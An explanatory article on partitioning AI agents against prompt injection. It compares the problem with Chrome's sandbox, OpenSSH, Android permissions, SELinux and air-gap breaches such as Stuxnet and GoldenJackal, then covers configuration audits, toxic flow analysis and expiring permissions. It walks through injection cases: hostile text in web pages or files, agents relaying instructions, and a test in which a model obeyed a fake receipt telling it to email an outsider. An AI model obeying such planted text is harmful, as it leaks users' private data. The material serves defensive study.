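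Attackers also still escape from the sandbox. In 2025, hackers targeting Russian media, schools and government bodies escaped through a flaw in Mojo, the system that Chrome's processes use to exchange messages, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025). In September 2026, Google fixed 230 vulnerabilities in one update, including one that attackers were already using, according to Markovic's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). In November it fixed another critical flaw that could let attackers escape the sandbox, according to WindowsForum's *Chrome Critical Update Fixes CVE-2026-134401 Sandbox Escape* (2026).

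The sandbox is still worth having because it usually forces an attacker to find two flaws instead of one. SecurityWeek made this point about another flaw, which attackers exploited in 2026 to run code inside the sandbox. They would probably have needed a second flaw to take over the computer, though the first might have been enough to steal data from the browser.

### An exit that agents don't have

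Chromium's developers also follow a rule about new code. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may have no more than two of the following:

- untrustworthy inputs;
- an unsafe programming language, such as C++, in which a memory error can let the input take control of the program;
- high privilege.

Meta modelled its Rule of Two for agents on this rule, but one way of complying with the original isn't available for agents. A developer whose code has to read strangers' data with high privilege can rewrite that code in a safer language. Chromium rewrote its reader for JSON, a common data format, in the language Rust. No model has a comparable guarantee that its input can't take control of it. The nearest equivalent is to use an ordinary script instead of a model for that step. A script could collect the published rates from 16 lenders' pages, for example, and no text on those pages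 could make it do anything else.

Even Chromium's developers make exceptions. On Windows, for example, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++, reads data from everywhere and is not sandboxed by default. The developers keep track of these exceptions and try to remove them over time, whereas users who leave an AI agent's connector switched on rarely make a note of it.

Chromium's developers have also moved partway towards Bernstein's view. They warn that they are "reaching the limits of sandboxing", because every compartment needs its own process, and processes use a lot of memory, especially on phones. The Rule of 2 has kept some features from shipping because a separate process for them would have used too many resources. About 70% of the serious security bugs were memory errors, and the team concluded that preventing them at source now took fewer resources than trying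 to contain them.

### Flaws in the messages between compartments

Provos and colleagues expected attackers to target the requests passed between the child and the monitor. In 2015 OpenSSH fixed such a flaw. On some systems the monitor accepted a second user name from the child partway through a login, so an attacker who had a valid account and had taken over the child could log in as another user. The attack didn't require breaking the separation between the processes, because the monitor accepted a message it should have refused.

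Hugo Lefeuvre and colleagues searched for such flaws systematically in 2023 with a tool called ConfFuzz, which simulates a hijacked compartment sending corrupted data to its neighbour. They tested it on 25 popular applications and 36 possible boundaries between compartments, and found 629 vulnerabilities. In one demonstration they extracted secret keys that isolation was supposed to protect. Many of these interfaces connected parts of a program that had always trusted each other, so the total is better evidence about splitting old software than about software designed in separate parts.

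The number of functions in an interface was unrelated to how many flaws it had. Similarly, even a short form for hand-offs between agents can be unsafe if one of its fields accepts free text.

Lefeuvre and others later surveyed 211 research projects and 61 systems in everyday use that split software into compartments. They found that the practice is still not mainstream and that developers who do it mostly work by hand with old mechanisms. A user is unlikely to design her own boundary well if professionals find the work this laborious.

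### Two apps that each obey the rule

Android apps have to declare the permissions they request, such as access to the microphone or the internet. In 2009 William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel proposed Kirin, a program that checks an app's permissions at installation and refuses dangerous combinations. One of its rules blocks any app that can detect when a call is in progress, use the microphone and access the internet, because an app with all three abilities could record calls and send them elsewhere. Meta's rule, published sixteen years later, has the same form.

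Enck and colleagues ran Kirin on 311 popular apps. It flagged ten, of which five did something dangerous and the other five had a reasonable need for the permissions they requested. Rules about combinations of permissions can therefore be selective. A similar rule for agents would be much more disruptive, since 98 of the 100 commercial agents in the earlier assessment would break it.

Soundcomber, which Roman Schlegel and colleagues built in 2011 as a demonstration, got round rules against one app having both microphone and internet access by using two apps, each with one of these permissions. The first listened to calls to a bank and picked out the credit card number as the caller spoke or typed it, so that the second could send it over the internet.

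The apps passed the number through settings that any app could change and any other could read. The first app encoded the number by switching the phone's vibration setting on and off, and the second read the changes. A 16-digit card number is about 54 bits, and the vibration setting carried 87 bits per second, so the transfer took less than a second. Turning the screen on and off, which carried about 5 bits per second, would have taken about ten seconds.

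This is the closest precedent for two agents on one computer, one with access to files and the other with access to the internet. Kirin checked each app separately, as a user does when checking each agent's settings in turn. A prompt-injected agent that can run commands could signal to another agent through a file's name or date. Putting the agents on separate machines removes most of these channels, but checking the messages between them does not, because they can signal without sending messages.

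An attacker using Soundcomber had to get their own code into both apps. An attacker on the web starts with no control over either agent but doesn't need to install anything, because an email can carry instructions to the agent in private mode and a web page can carry them to the other agent.

An attacker may need to compromise only one of the two agents. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues showed in 2011 that Android apps with no permissions could get benign apps to use their own permissions on request. An agent that answers another agent's questions can be misused in the same way. Felt and colleagues proposed reducing an app's permissions when it receives a message from a less privileged app, which is close to a low-water-mark rule.

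### When the user operates the boundary

In 2009, the computer scientist Butler Lampson proposed that people use two machines, which could be virtual machines on the same hardware. The green machine would hold whatever mattered to the user and communicate only with parties who could be held accountable. The red machine could connect to anything and run any program, and an attack on it would do little harm. This proposal is the closest precedent for private mode and internet mode. The user has to decide which machine each file and link belongs on.

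In 2012, Amit Vasudevan and colleagues described Lockdown, a computer of this kind that they had built. It gave each environment the hardware in turn, and an external device showed which one was running. Switching took 13 to 31 seconds, which the researchers thought users might find intolerable. Someone who switched 20 times a day would wait about four to ten minutes in total.

Qubes OS, first released in full in 2012, is the best-known system of this kind in practical use. It runs separate virtual machines, called qubes, for purposes such as work, banking and untrusted browsing, and gives their windows borders of different colours. A qube that stores passwords can be set up without a network connection. To copy text between qubes, the user has to press an extra key combination in each one, so a hijacked qube can't read text meant for another.

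Qubes can also sanitise PDFs from untrusted sources. A disposable qube opens the PDF and converts each page to pixels, and a trusted qube builds a new PDF from them. Malicious code in the original doesn't survive because only pixels pass between the qubes, just as typed hand-offs keep out instructions by restricting what can pass. This works less well for an agent, because the pixels still show the attacker's text, and an agent that can read images will read it.

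The project estimates its user base from the computers that download updates, and its estimates have been in the tens of thousands. That suggests few people will put up with this much separation, although Qubes also needs suitable hardware and some knowledge of Linux, and most computer users have never heard of it. The counts also don't show whether users keep their qubes separate, since someone who regularly does her banking in the browsing qube would still be counted.

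SELinux is a better comparison, because different people have operated the same mechanism. The US National Security Agency released it in 2000 as an addition to Linux. SELinux limits each program to the files and connections that a written policy allows. When the policy is wrong, the program fails, often with an obscure message. An administrator can get the program working again by typing `setenforce 0`, which turns off SELinux's enforcement until the next restart. Advice to do this became so common that a Linux engineer set up a website called stopdisablingselinux.com. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many administrators followed it.

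A 2011 usability study by Cliffe Schreuders, Tanya McGill and Christian Payne gives some firmer evidence. They asked people to confine applications with SELinux, its rival AppArmor, and the researchers' own system, which is based on what each program is for. Policies written with the researchers' system were more likely to end up enforced, and they left less exposed. The researchers were testing their own design, but the results suggest that people abandon or botch such boundaries partly because the tools are hard to use.

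The developers of Fedora, a version of Linux, first tried a strict SELinux policy covering the whole system, but it broke too much. In 2004 they switched to a policy that confined only selected programs, mainly those exposed to the network, and turned it on by default. In theory this protected less than the strict policy, but people were able to leave it on.

Android has gone much further, enforcing SELinux rules throughout the system since version 5.0 in 2014. The owner of an ordinary phone can't turn them off and has probably never heard of them. Google and the phone makers write the policy, and they find out before release if it breaks something. That is easier on a phone, where the system software is fixed, than on a server, which each administrator sets up differently. Even so, comparing the two histories makes it hard to blame the mechanism.

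A partition between agents is currently much closer to SELinux on a server. The user writes the policy, finds its mistakes while trying to get something done, and can switch it off.

### Four agent runtimes

In May 2026, Lukas Pirch and colleagues published *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, which compares agent runtimes (the harness plus the agent's memory) with operating systems. They tested four runtimes with 16 attacks. Some attacks came from another person who could message the agent, and others from a malicious add-on. An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in three tries.

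| Runtime | Approach | Succeeded | Failed | Didn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Designed for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very little code | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Ordinary sandboxing blocked all five attacks that tried to reach protected parts of the computer, for example to steal stored credentials. These attacks failed on Nanobot, whose sandbox the researchers had turned on for the test, and worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox unless the user turns one on. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, because it runs only on Linux, so a typical user of either program would not have had this protection.

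Egress control was less consistent. Only NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses, and all four runtimes allowed messages to strangers. These agents talk to their owners through a chat service, so a filter that can only allow or block the whole service can't block strangers without also blocking the owner. Egress rules therefore have to cover recipients as well as sites.

The main tests used an open model, Qwen3.5. When Pirch and colleagues tried the successful attacks with GPT-5.5, six of seven still worked on IronClaw, but only five of 16 did on OpenClaw. They conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks, but the drop on OpenClaw is not negligible. A determined attacker would probably do better, because they hadn't adapted the attacks to GPT-5.5.

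The most serious finding is that all four runtimes put trusted and untrusted data into one context, with no deliberate separation between tools. An operating system gives each program its own memory, and programs exchange only the data they are set up to exchange. Running each of an agent's tools in its own container doesn't achieve this separation, because all the results return to the same context.

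Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, points out that a hijacked agent that can work on any site effectively bypasses Site Isolation, because it can read one site and type into another even though the renderers remain separate. Google's design limits each task to relevant sites, with one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A check that never sees web content decides what goes on the lists. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them.

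Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own small context, and summarising or sanitising what passes from one to the next. Separating the contexts is privilege separation as OpenSSH practises it. Summarising or sanitising what passes between them has the same weakness as a reader agent's summary, and it conflicts with Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*. The guidelines tell developers to assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output, and to either send that output to a sandboxed process or limit it to simple types, such as a list of numbers.

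File permissions, separate accounts and network limits carry over to agents almost unchanged, because they work on the software around the model. The monitor's way of checking requests carries over only if the requests are as simple as OpenSSH's. OpenSSH's monitor identifies each type of request by a number and accepts only the types allowed at that moment, so it doesn't have to work out what a message from the child process means. An agent that receives a paragraph from another agent has to interpret it, and interpreting text is how agents get hijacked.

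This also weakens the argument that an attacker needs two flaws. An attacker who goes through OpenSSH's child has to find a bug in it and a different bug in the monitor to take over the server. If one attempt in 100 got past each, independently, one in 10,000 would get past both. But two agents that exchange free text often run on the same model. A paragraph that fools the first can include an instruction to pass it on, and there is little reason to expect the second to stop 99 out of 100 such paragraphs.

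## What air-gapped networks show

Every boundary inside a computer leaves some channel open for requests, and attackers look for flaws in that channel. An air gap is supposed to leave no channel. The protected network has no cable, Wi-Fi or telephone link to any less trusted network, so a software bug can't open a connection between them, and data gets in or out only if a person carries it.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies separate their classified networks from the internet in this way. According to the security company ESET, organisations also air-gap voting systems and the industrial control systems that run power grids. Industrial control systems are computers that open valves, set motor speeds and report what the machinery is doing.

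### Gaps, diodes, guards and firewalls

People often say "air-gapped" when they mean a weaker kind of separation. A firewall joins two networks and passes the traffic its rules allow, usually in both directions.

A data diode also joins two networks, but is built so that data can move only one way. A typical one is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't even confirm that a message arrived. The sender therefore has to repeat its data or add error-correcting codes.

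Governments move files between networks of different classification through a guarded transfer station, a computer connected to both networks that inspects each file before passing it on. It may check the file's format and classification label, search for forbidden words, and hold some files for a human reviewer.

| Arrangement | What can cross | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Whatever people carry | The people and the drives they use |
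| Data diode | Anything, in one direction | The hardware, and whoever chose the direction |
| Guarded transfer | Items that pass inspection | The inspection rules, the station's software and the reviewers |
| Firewall | Any traffic that fits the rules | The rules, the firewall's software, and the absence of a way round it |

The right direction for a diode depends on the threat. US nuclear rules require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication" with other systems, according to a 2003 article on the Information Security News mailing list. Engineers outside can then read a reactor's measurements, but nobody outside can send it a command. An archive of secret documents needs the diode reversed, so that documents can enter but not leave.

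Private mode resembles the archive. A diode that only lets data in would not keep hostile text out of private mode, just as one that only lets data out does not keep measurements secret.

### Looking for the gap

In May 2011 Seán McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's centre for responding to cyber incidents, told a congressional subcommittee what his teams had found in hundreds of assessments at private companies. He said that "in no case" was the network that runs the machinery separated from the office network. The teams found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases up to 250 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, 2011).

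The department assessed only companies that asked, so the sites were not a random sample. Some companies may have asked because they already had a problem, which would raise the figure, while others may have been more careful than average, which would lower it. A count of connections also doesn't distinguish a link behind a well-kept firewall from a forgotten modem.

McGurk later joined a security firm and told FedScoop that he had by then done more than 500 assessments around the world. Each time, he said, someone had told him that the systems were not connected, and it had never been true. He still gave the average as about 11 connections, so he may have been repeating his old figure. But if he remembered the conversations correctly, the owners' belief that their systems were separate was almost no evidence that they were.

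Eric Byres, the chief technology officer of Tofino Security, explained why this happens. He warned an industry conference that the gap between factory and business networks is a myth, because people will always find other ways to get data to where they need it (Automation World, 2013). A control system needs software fixes, virus definitions, and new settings from the engineers who designed the process. Without a cable, someone brings these in on a laptop or a USB drive, which is harder for the company to monitor than a cable. Byres had a commercial interest in this argument, since Tofino sold firewalls for industrial networks.

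*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey by the training company SANS, gives more recent figures from 330 people who work in industrial security. In the previous year, 22% of their organisations had a security incident, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. About 31% had no formal central list of the points where people could connect remotely.

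Nobody inspected these sites, and the survey did not ask whether anyone had a true air gap, so it is weaker evidence than McGurk's on that question. But an organisation that can't list its remote connections can't reliably say that it has none.

### Davis-Besse, 2003

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, even though the company's firewall blocked the port the worm used. Slammer spread between Microsoft database servers by sending copies of itself to random internet addresses. The plant's staff had believed the firewall protected them, according to OODA Loop (2003).

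The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) traces how Slammer reached the plant network. The worm infected a server at the firm of a consultant who supplied software to the company. It then entered the company's office network through the consultant's leased line, which connected behind the firewall, and spread to the connected plant network. The traffic overloaded the plant's computers. Operators lost a display of safety readings for 4 hours 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes.

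The plant network therefore had no air gap, only a firewall that could be bypassed. The damage was small. The reactor had been out of operation for almost a year, the safety display had an analogue backup, and the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working.

In February 2002 the commission had issued an order alerting plant operators to exactly this kind of outside connection. The company's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before the worm appeared. Afterwards the company required a record of every external connection and put a second firewall between the office and the plant.

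A real air gap would have stopped Slammer. The worm existed only in a server's memory and travelled only over networks, so it could not have crossed on a USB drive.

### agent.btz, 2008

The US military kept its classified networks disconnected from the internet, but a worm called agent.btz reached them on removable drives. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, described the attack in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. Someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread to classified and unclassified systems.

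The worm relied on a Windows feature called autorun, which started a program from a drive as soon as someone plugged the drive in. Soldiers used drives heavily because network connections in the field were poor. Nobody inspected the drives that went from unclassified machines to classified ones.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service and called the result a "digital beachhead" from which data could have gone to foreign servers, but he did not say that any data had. The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 and did not allow them again until 2010, with restrictions.

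### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, was built to damage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread on USB drives through a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so a user only had to open the drive's folder to infect the machine. Nobody has publicly established how the first copy got into the plant. Contractors are the most likely carriers, because the earliest known infections were at Iranian companies that supplied industrial equipment.

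Once inside, the worm searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers. When it found one, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and played back normal readings to the operators. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. The worm's designers couldn't count on communicating with it across the air gap, so they had built in everything it needed for the sabotage.

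Stuxnet could damage Iran's centrifuges without sending anything back out, so blocking outbound traffic would not have stopped it. Blocking outbound traffic also would not stop an injection that only changes the interest rate in the woman's notes.

### The defence secretary's office, 2025

The Pentagon has separate networks for unclassified, secret and top-secret material. The unclassified one reaches parts of the internet through a firewall. *Hegseth had an unsecured internet line set up in his office* (Associated Press, carried by Scripps News, April 2025) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had an ordinary internet line at his desk that bypassed the Pentagon's security. Two unnamed people said he used it to run the messaging app Signal on a personal computer. Before that, he had gone to the back of his office to get Wi-Fi. At times he had three computers around the desk: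 his own, one for classified information and one for sensitive defence information.

Officials call such a connection a "dirty line". Other Pentagon offices have used dirty lines to visit websites that the official networks block. A Pentagon spokesman said Hegseth had never used Signal on his government computer.

The DoD Inspector General (2025) gave a different account in December. Communications staff described a monitor, keyboard and mouse in the office, connected by cable to Hegseth's personal phone. The phone stayed outside the secretary's suite, where the rules don't allow phones. The staff installed the system on 27 February, and officials removed it by late April. Hegseth said he had wanted to receive non-official messages during the workday and that his staff had found a compliant way to do it. The inspector general could not determine whether the system met the security rules.

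The line did not connect a classified network to the internet in either account. But Hegseth could read one screen and type on another, which no firewall or diode can prevent. On 15 March he sent details of air strikes in Yemen to a Signal group of 19 people, including a journalist, about two hours before the strikes began. Some details matched an email that Central Command had classified as secret. Hegseth said he had judged that they didn't need to be classified, which he had the authority to decide. The inspector general found that he had still broken the rules by sending non-public information from a personal phone over an unapproved app. The inspector general did not connect that message to the system in Hegseth's office.

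Others had also gone around the official channels. The inspector general lists seven earlier reports, over five years, on defence staff using messaging systems against policy. Air Force personnel who handled shipments to Ukraine through Romania sent official information over public networks, partly because the Air Force had not given them the equipment to use approved ones. During the pandemic, some teleworkers used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops because their organisations were unprepared. These people bypassed approved systems to get their work done, much as VanZile did when he opened his home assistant's egress.

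### Tools built to cross a gap

ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of malicious software built to attack air-gapped networks. All were designed for espionage, targeted Windows, and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three quarters used autorun or malicious shortcut files, the methods of agent.btz and Stuxnet.

Most of these tools first infected an ordinary computer with an internet connection and waited for someone to plug in a drive. A few needed an accomplice on site. About half could only carry data out, so once they were inside, the attacker couldn't correct them or give them new tasks.

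ESET counted only software with a hidden offline channel between the isolated machine and the attacker. Slammer had no such channel, so the Davis-Besse infection would not qualify. The finding about USB drives therefore describes what attackers build when they know there is a gap, and doesn't show that drives cause more failures than forgotten cables.

ESET later investigated a group called GoldenJackal and reconstructed how it carried out one of these attacks, on a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019.

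1. Someone plugs a USB drive into an infected computer that has internet access. A worm copies itself to the drive, probably disguised as a folder, along with a program that ESET named GoldenDealer.
2. Someone plugs the drive into the isolated computer and opens the false folder. GoldenDealer installs itself and writes a description of the machine to the drive.
3. The drive goes back to the connected computer. GoldenDealer sends the description to the attackers and saves the programs they send in reply.
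4. The drive returns to the isolated computer, where GoldenDealer runs the new programs without anyone clicking on anything.
5. Stolen files leave on the drive's next trip out.

ESET never found the worm or the component that copies files to the drive, and inferred both from the other components. It also doesn't know how GoldenJackal infected the first computer. From May 2022 to March 2024, the group attacked a government organisation in the European Union with a second, entirely different set of tools. ESET considers it unusual for one group to build two such toolsets in five years, because breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one.

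The procedure is also slow, because the drive has to make two round trips before any files come out. If an embassy clerk takes it across and back once a week, the attackers don't get the first document until the second week, and if the drive is lost, they have to start over.

### Sound, heat and radio

For more than a decade, Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have shown in laboratory attacks that an air-gapped computer can signal to a nearby device without a drive or a cable. The table lists the highest speeds they reported for three methods, and how long each would take to send a 128-bit encryption key.

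| Method | Receiver | Greatest distance | Top speed | Time for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitWhisper: heat from the processor | Temperature sensors in another computer | 40 cm | 8 bits per hour | 16 hours |
| Fansmitter: noise from the cooling fan | A phone's microphone | 8 m | 900 bits per hour | 8.5 minutes |
| AirHopper: radio waves from the screen cable | A phone's FM radio | 7 m | 480 bits per second | 0.3 seconds |

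Each method works only if malicious software is already on the isolated computer and the attacker controls a receiver nearby. Attackers have usually installed that software with a USB drive, which can also carry gigabytes of data back out. ESET found claims that these methods had been used in real attacks but no publicly analysed case, and it advised defenders to deal with USB drives first.

The lack of cases is good evidence about priorities. It is weaker evidence that nobody has leaked data through signals such as fan noise, because these don't leave files for an investigator to examine, as a drive does.

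### The gaps nobody reports on

The failures in this section are only those that somebody noticed. When an air gap stops or deters an attack, there is usually no report. We therefore can't tell from the seventeen known toolkits whether attackers have crossed one gap in ten or one in ten thousand.

Undetected breaches bias the record the other way. Security companies learn about new malware from the computers that run their products, and isolated computers don't send them reports. SecurityWeek notes that one of the 17 toolkits, USBStealer, dates to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. The security company Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks have monitoring, according to Sivesind (2026) in *OT/ICS Report*. In 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began with someone's hunch that something was wrong.

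Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this evidence. The case for air gaps rests on how hard they have been to cross. Every group known to have built a toolkit for crossing them was skilled and persistent, and most criminals have easier targets. An air gap also leaves defenders with fewer routes to watch. After agent.btz, the Pentagon could ban removable drives, but no comparable order would close every route into a network connected to the internet.

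Weaker forms of separation also seem to help. Commenting on Dragos's cases, the SANS Institute writes that in well-structured industrial networks the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". Both companies sell industrial security services, and well-structured sites probably have better staff too, so network structure may not fully explain the difference.

### What changes when the cargo is text

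McGurk's experience applies most directly to agents. Many companies told him that their systems were separate, and all of them were wrong. A user with two agents has far fewer connections to track than a power company, but she is also relying on a belief that her systems are separate, and she has no visiting team to check it.

Influencing an agent in private mode is easier than attacking an air-gapped network. GoldenJackal had to write software for both sides of the gap and get an embassy employee to open a false folder. Someone who wants to influence the agent only has to write a paragraph on a page of mortgage rates and wait for the woman to carry it in. Windows users also gained a defence in 2011, when Microsoft turned off autorun for USB drives on older versions of Windows, so that files on a drive did nothing until someone opened them. The woman can't protect her agent this way, because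 it has to read the text to use it. The nearest equivalent is a form with restricted fields.

Getting data out is still hard. If the injected agent has no outbound connection, it can only hide the loan amount in something the woman will send out herself, as GoldenJackal hid files on the returning drive. In the divided mortgage job, that is the letter to the broker, which helps the attacker only if he can read the broker's mail.

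That protection weakens as hand-offs become more frequent. GoldenJackal's two round trips involve four crossings, which take about two weeks with the embassy's drive, while two agents that exchange a file every five minutes make four crossings in twenty minutes. An attacker who receives something back each time can also find out what failed and try again. Half of the toolkits ESET studied did not allow this.

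Crossings between agents are also harder to see than physical ones. The Pentagon has cabinets outside important offices where visitors leave their phones, and the inspector general obtained photographs of the cable arrangement. At Davis-Besse, anyone could have traced the consultant's line to the wall, though nobody did. A user connects two agents by changing a setting, which changes nothing visible in the room. However, software can automatically log every hand-off between agents, while the soldiers who carried drives between networks in 2008 left no such record.

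The attackers differ too. Governments air-gap their most valuable systems, so the known cases mostly involve spies who wanted one particular target and were willing to spend years on it. Hardly anyone would spend years trying to get a mortgage offer. Slammer is a better guide to the woman's case than Stuxnet, because it sent itself to random addresses and reached a nuclear plant through a connection someone had left open.

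## How a partition is kept intact

After the Slammer worm, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant required a record of outside connections. That record helps only if someone keeps checking it against the actual wiring. The settings that separate two agents need the same regular checks, because a user rarely notices when she connects them.

### Configuration audits

OpenClaw has a configuration audit command that checks an installation for risky settings, from weak passwords to open chat groups. The audit labels four groups of problems "drift".

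| OpenClaw's name | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Exec filesystem drift | The user has denied the tools that change files, but the agent can still run commands outside a sandbox | Commands can change the files anyway |
| Exec approval drift | The list of approved commands includes an interpreter such as Python, with no check on the code it runs | One approval covers almost anything |
| Policy drift | The user has filled in the sandbox settings, but sandbox mode is off | The settings do nothing |
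| Runtime expectation drift | The user assumes that commands run in the sandbox, but the default is now "auto" | With the sandbox off, commands run on the host computer |

The audit looks for settings that contradict each other or probably don't do what the user thinks, and a new installation can have both. Its name is slightly misleading, because it doesn't compare the settings with earlier ones. It also has no information about which agent the woman with the mortgage wants to keep away from her files. If she connects her email to the internet agent, no settings contradict each other, so the audit may report nothing.

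She can give the software that information by writing her rules in a file, which OpenClaw's *Policy* feature compares with the live settings. Once a check passes, she can record a hash, a short fingerprint of the rules and the settings. OpenClaw's *Accept and watch policy state* describes a command that repeats the check every two seconds and reports when the fingerprint no longer matches. The command doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, so if she accepts each new fingerprint without looking at what changed, she approves whatever the setup has drifted into.

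An OpenClaw audit takes little time, but its automatic fix only tightens file permissions and closes open chat groups, leaving the rest to the user. She can also suppress findings, according to OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, and the report then carries only a note that it may be filtered. The audit warns her if OpenClaw's own settings are in a folder that iCloud or Dropbox synchronises, but it doesn't check the folder with the mortgage offer, which may sync to the internet agent's computer just as easily.

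### Toxic flow analysis

Two tools with sensible settings can still be dangerous together. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group within the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis to find such combinations before an attacker does. It labels each tool by what it can do and searches for sequences of tool calls that end in a leak. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines a data-leak flow as a set of tools that together meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, though one tool may meet several.

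The method is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the woman's original agent, before she split the job, has five tools.

| Tool | Brings in untrusted text | Exposes private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load_page` | Yes | No | Yes, in the page's address |
| `read_file` | Yes, because other people wrote some of her files | Yes | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| `calculate` | No | No | No |
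| `set_reminder` | No | No | No |

A leak needs one tool from each column, so

number of leak paths = untrusted sources × private sources × ways out = 2 × 1 × 2 = 4

One path is the attack from the mortgage example, where the loan amount leaves in an email. A second is the same, except that the loan amount leaves in a web address. The other two start from an injection in one of her own files, and the data leaves by email in one and in a web address in the other.

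| Tool removed | Untrusted sources | Private sources | Ways out | Leak paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| `calculate` | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| `send_email` | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `load_page` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `read_file` | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Removing `read_file` breaks every path and leaves an agent in internet mode. Keeping `read_file` requires removing both `load_page` and `send_email`, which leaves an agent in private mode.

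The answer depends on giving each tool every label that applies to it. Someone who gave each tool only its most obvious label would find a single path, remove `send_email` and think the problem was solved, but the agent could still leak the loan amount by putting it in a web address.

Invariant Labs also defines a destructive flow, which needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage. An agent in private mode that can delete files is therefore at risk if it reads untrusted content, even if it cannot send any data out.

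Snyk's *Agent Scan* automates the search. It finds the agents and tools installed on a computer, and a company can have it run in the background on every machine. It has to start a local tool server to list what the server offers, so it asks for consent first. It also sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk, which a company with secret projects may not want. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, encourages teams to use the technique, but in April 2026 Thoughtworks still rated it "Assess", one step short of recommending a trial.

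A clean scan is weak evidence that software from an unknown source is safe. In 2025, *When MCP Servers Attack* tested the scanner's predecessor on 120 deliberately malicious tool servers, and the predecessor flagged four. It analysed tool descriptions and the flow of data between tools, but largely ignored the rest of each server. But the test used an early version, and detecting malicious tools is a different task from detecting unsafe combinations of legitimate ones.

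The more serious gap for a partition is that the scanner in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) follows chains of tools only within one server. It stops there because separate servers can also share data through files, web requests, prompts or credentials, which are much harder to trace. Two agents can share data in the same ways, so if the woman scans each agent separately, both will pass even if a shared folder connects them. She should therefore combine the tools of any two agents that have an unplanned connection and count the paths again.

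She also has to repeat the count whenever she adds a tool, because tools that supply a missing capability are common. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found 121 tool servers that could bring in outside content, 149 that could read private data and 89 that could reach the network.

### Permissions that expire

In March the woman connected her email to the internet agent for a ten-minute task, and in June it was still connected. If the permission had expired after an hour, the connection would have ended the same day.

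*CreepScope*, published in October 2026, proposes a measure of leftover access. At each step of a job, it counts the permissions the agent could use but doesn't need for that step, and then adds up the counts:

exposure = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of permissions available at step *t*, and Pₜ is the set that the step needs. For example, a job might require the agent to read a file, change a setting and send a message, each of which needs a different permission.

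| How the agent gets permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static: all three from the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| On demand: each when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Step lease: each for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers replayed 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps under each rule. Mean exposure was 26 with static permissions, 13 with on-demand permissions and zero with step leases. It was 117.33 for an agent with full access, including permissions its job never used.

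The zero follows from the simulation's design and isn't a field result. The simulation gave the software the exact permission each step needed, and no real system has that information. The 26 and the 13 are also largely arithmetic. When every step needs one new permission, a job of *n* steps scores *n*(*n* − 1) with static permissions and half that with on-demand ones, so equal numbers of four-, five-, six- and seven-step jobs average exactly 26 and 13. The formula shows why long jobs deserve more care, since doubling the number of steps more than quadruples the exposure.

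CreepScope separately counts the permissions that remain after their last use. There were 13 under static, on-demand and full access alike. Granting permissions later therefore does not reduce the number left over, and only expiry or withdrawal can remove them.

A small test put a real model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail program, where it had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt then instructed the model to send a second message to an outsider, and the model tried to do so every time. The message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send persisted, and in none of the three that used step leases. Every run finished its legitimate work. This shows that a lease can stop an action even after the model has followed an injected instruction. However, the test covered only one workflow and one old, small model,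 and the three repeats of each condition gave identical results.

The timing of the fake receipt also mattered. An injection that arrived before the legitimate message went out could redirect that message while the lease was still valid, and the software mainly checked which action the agent took, not the details of the action.

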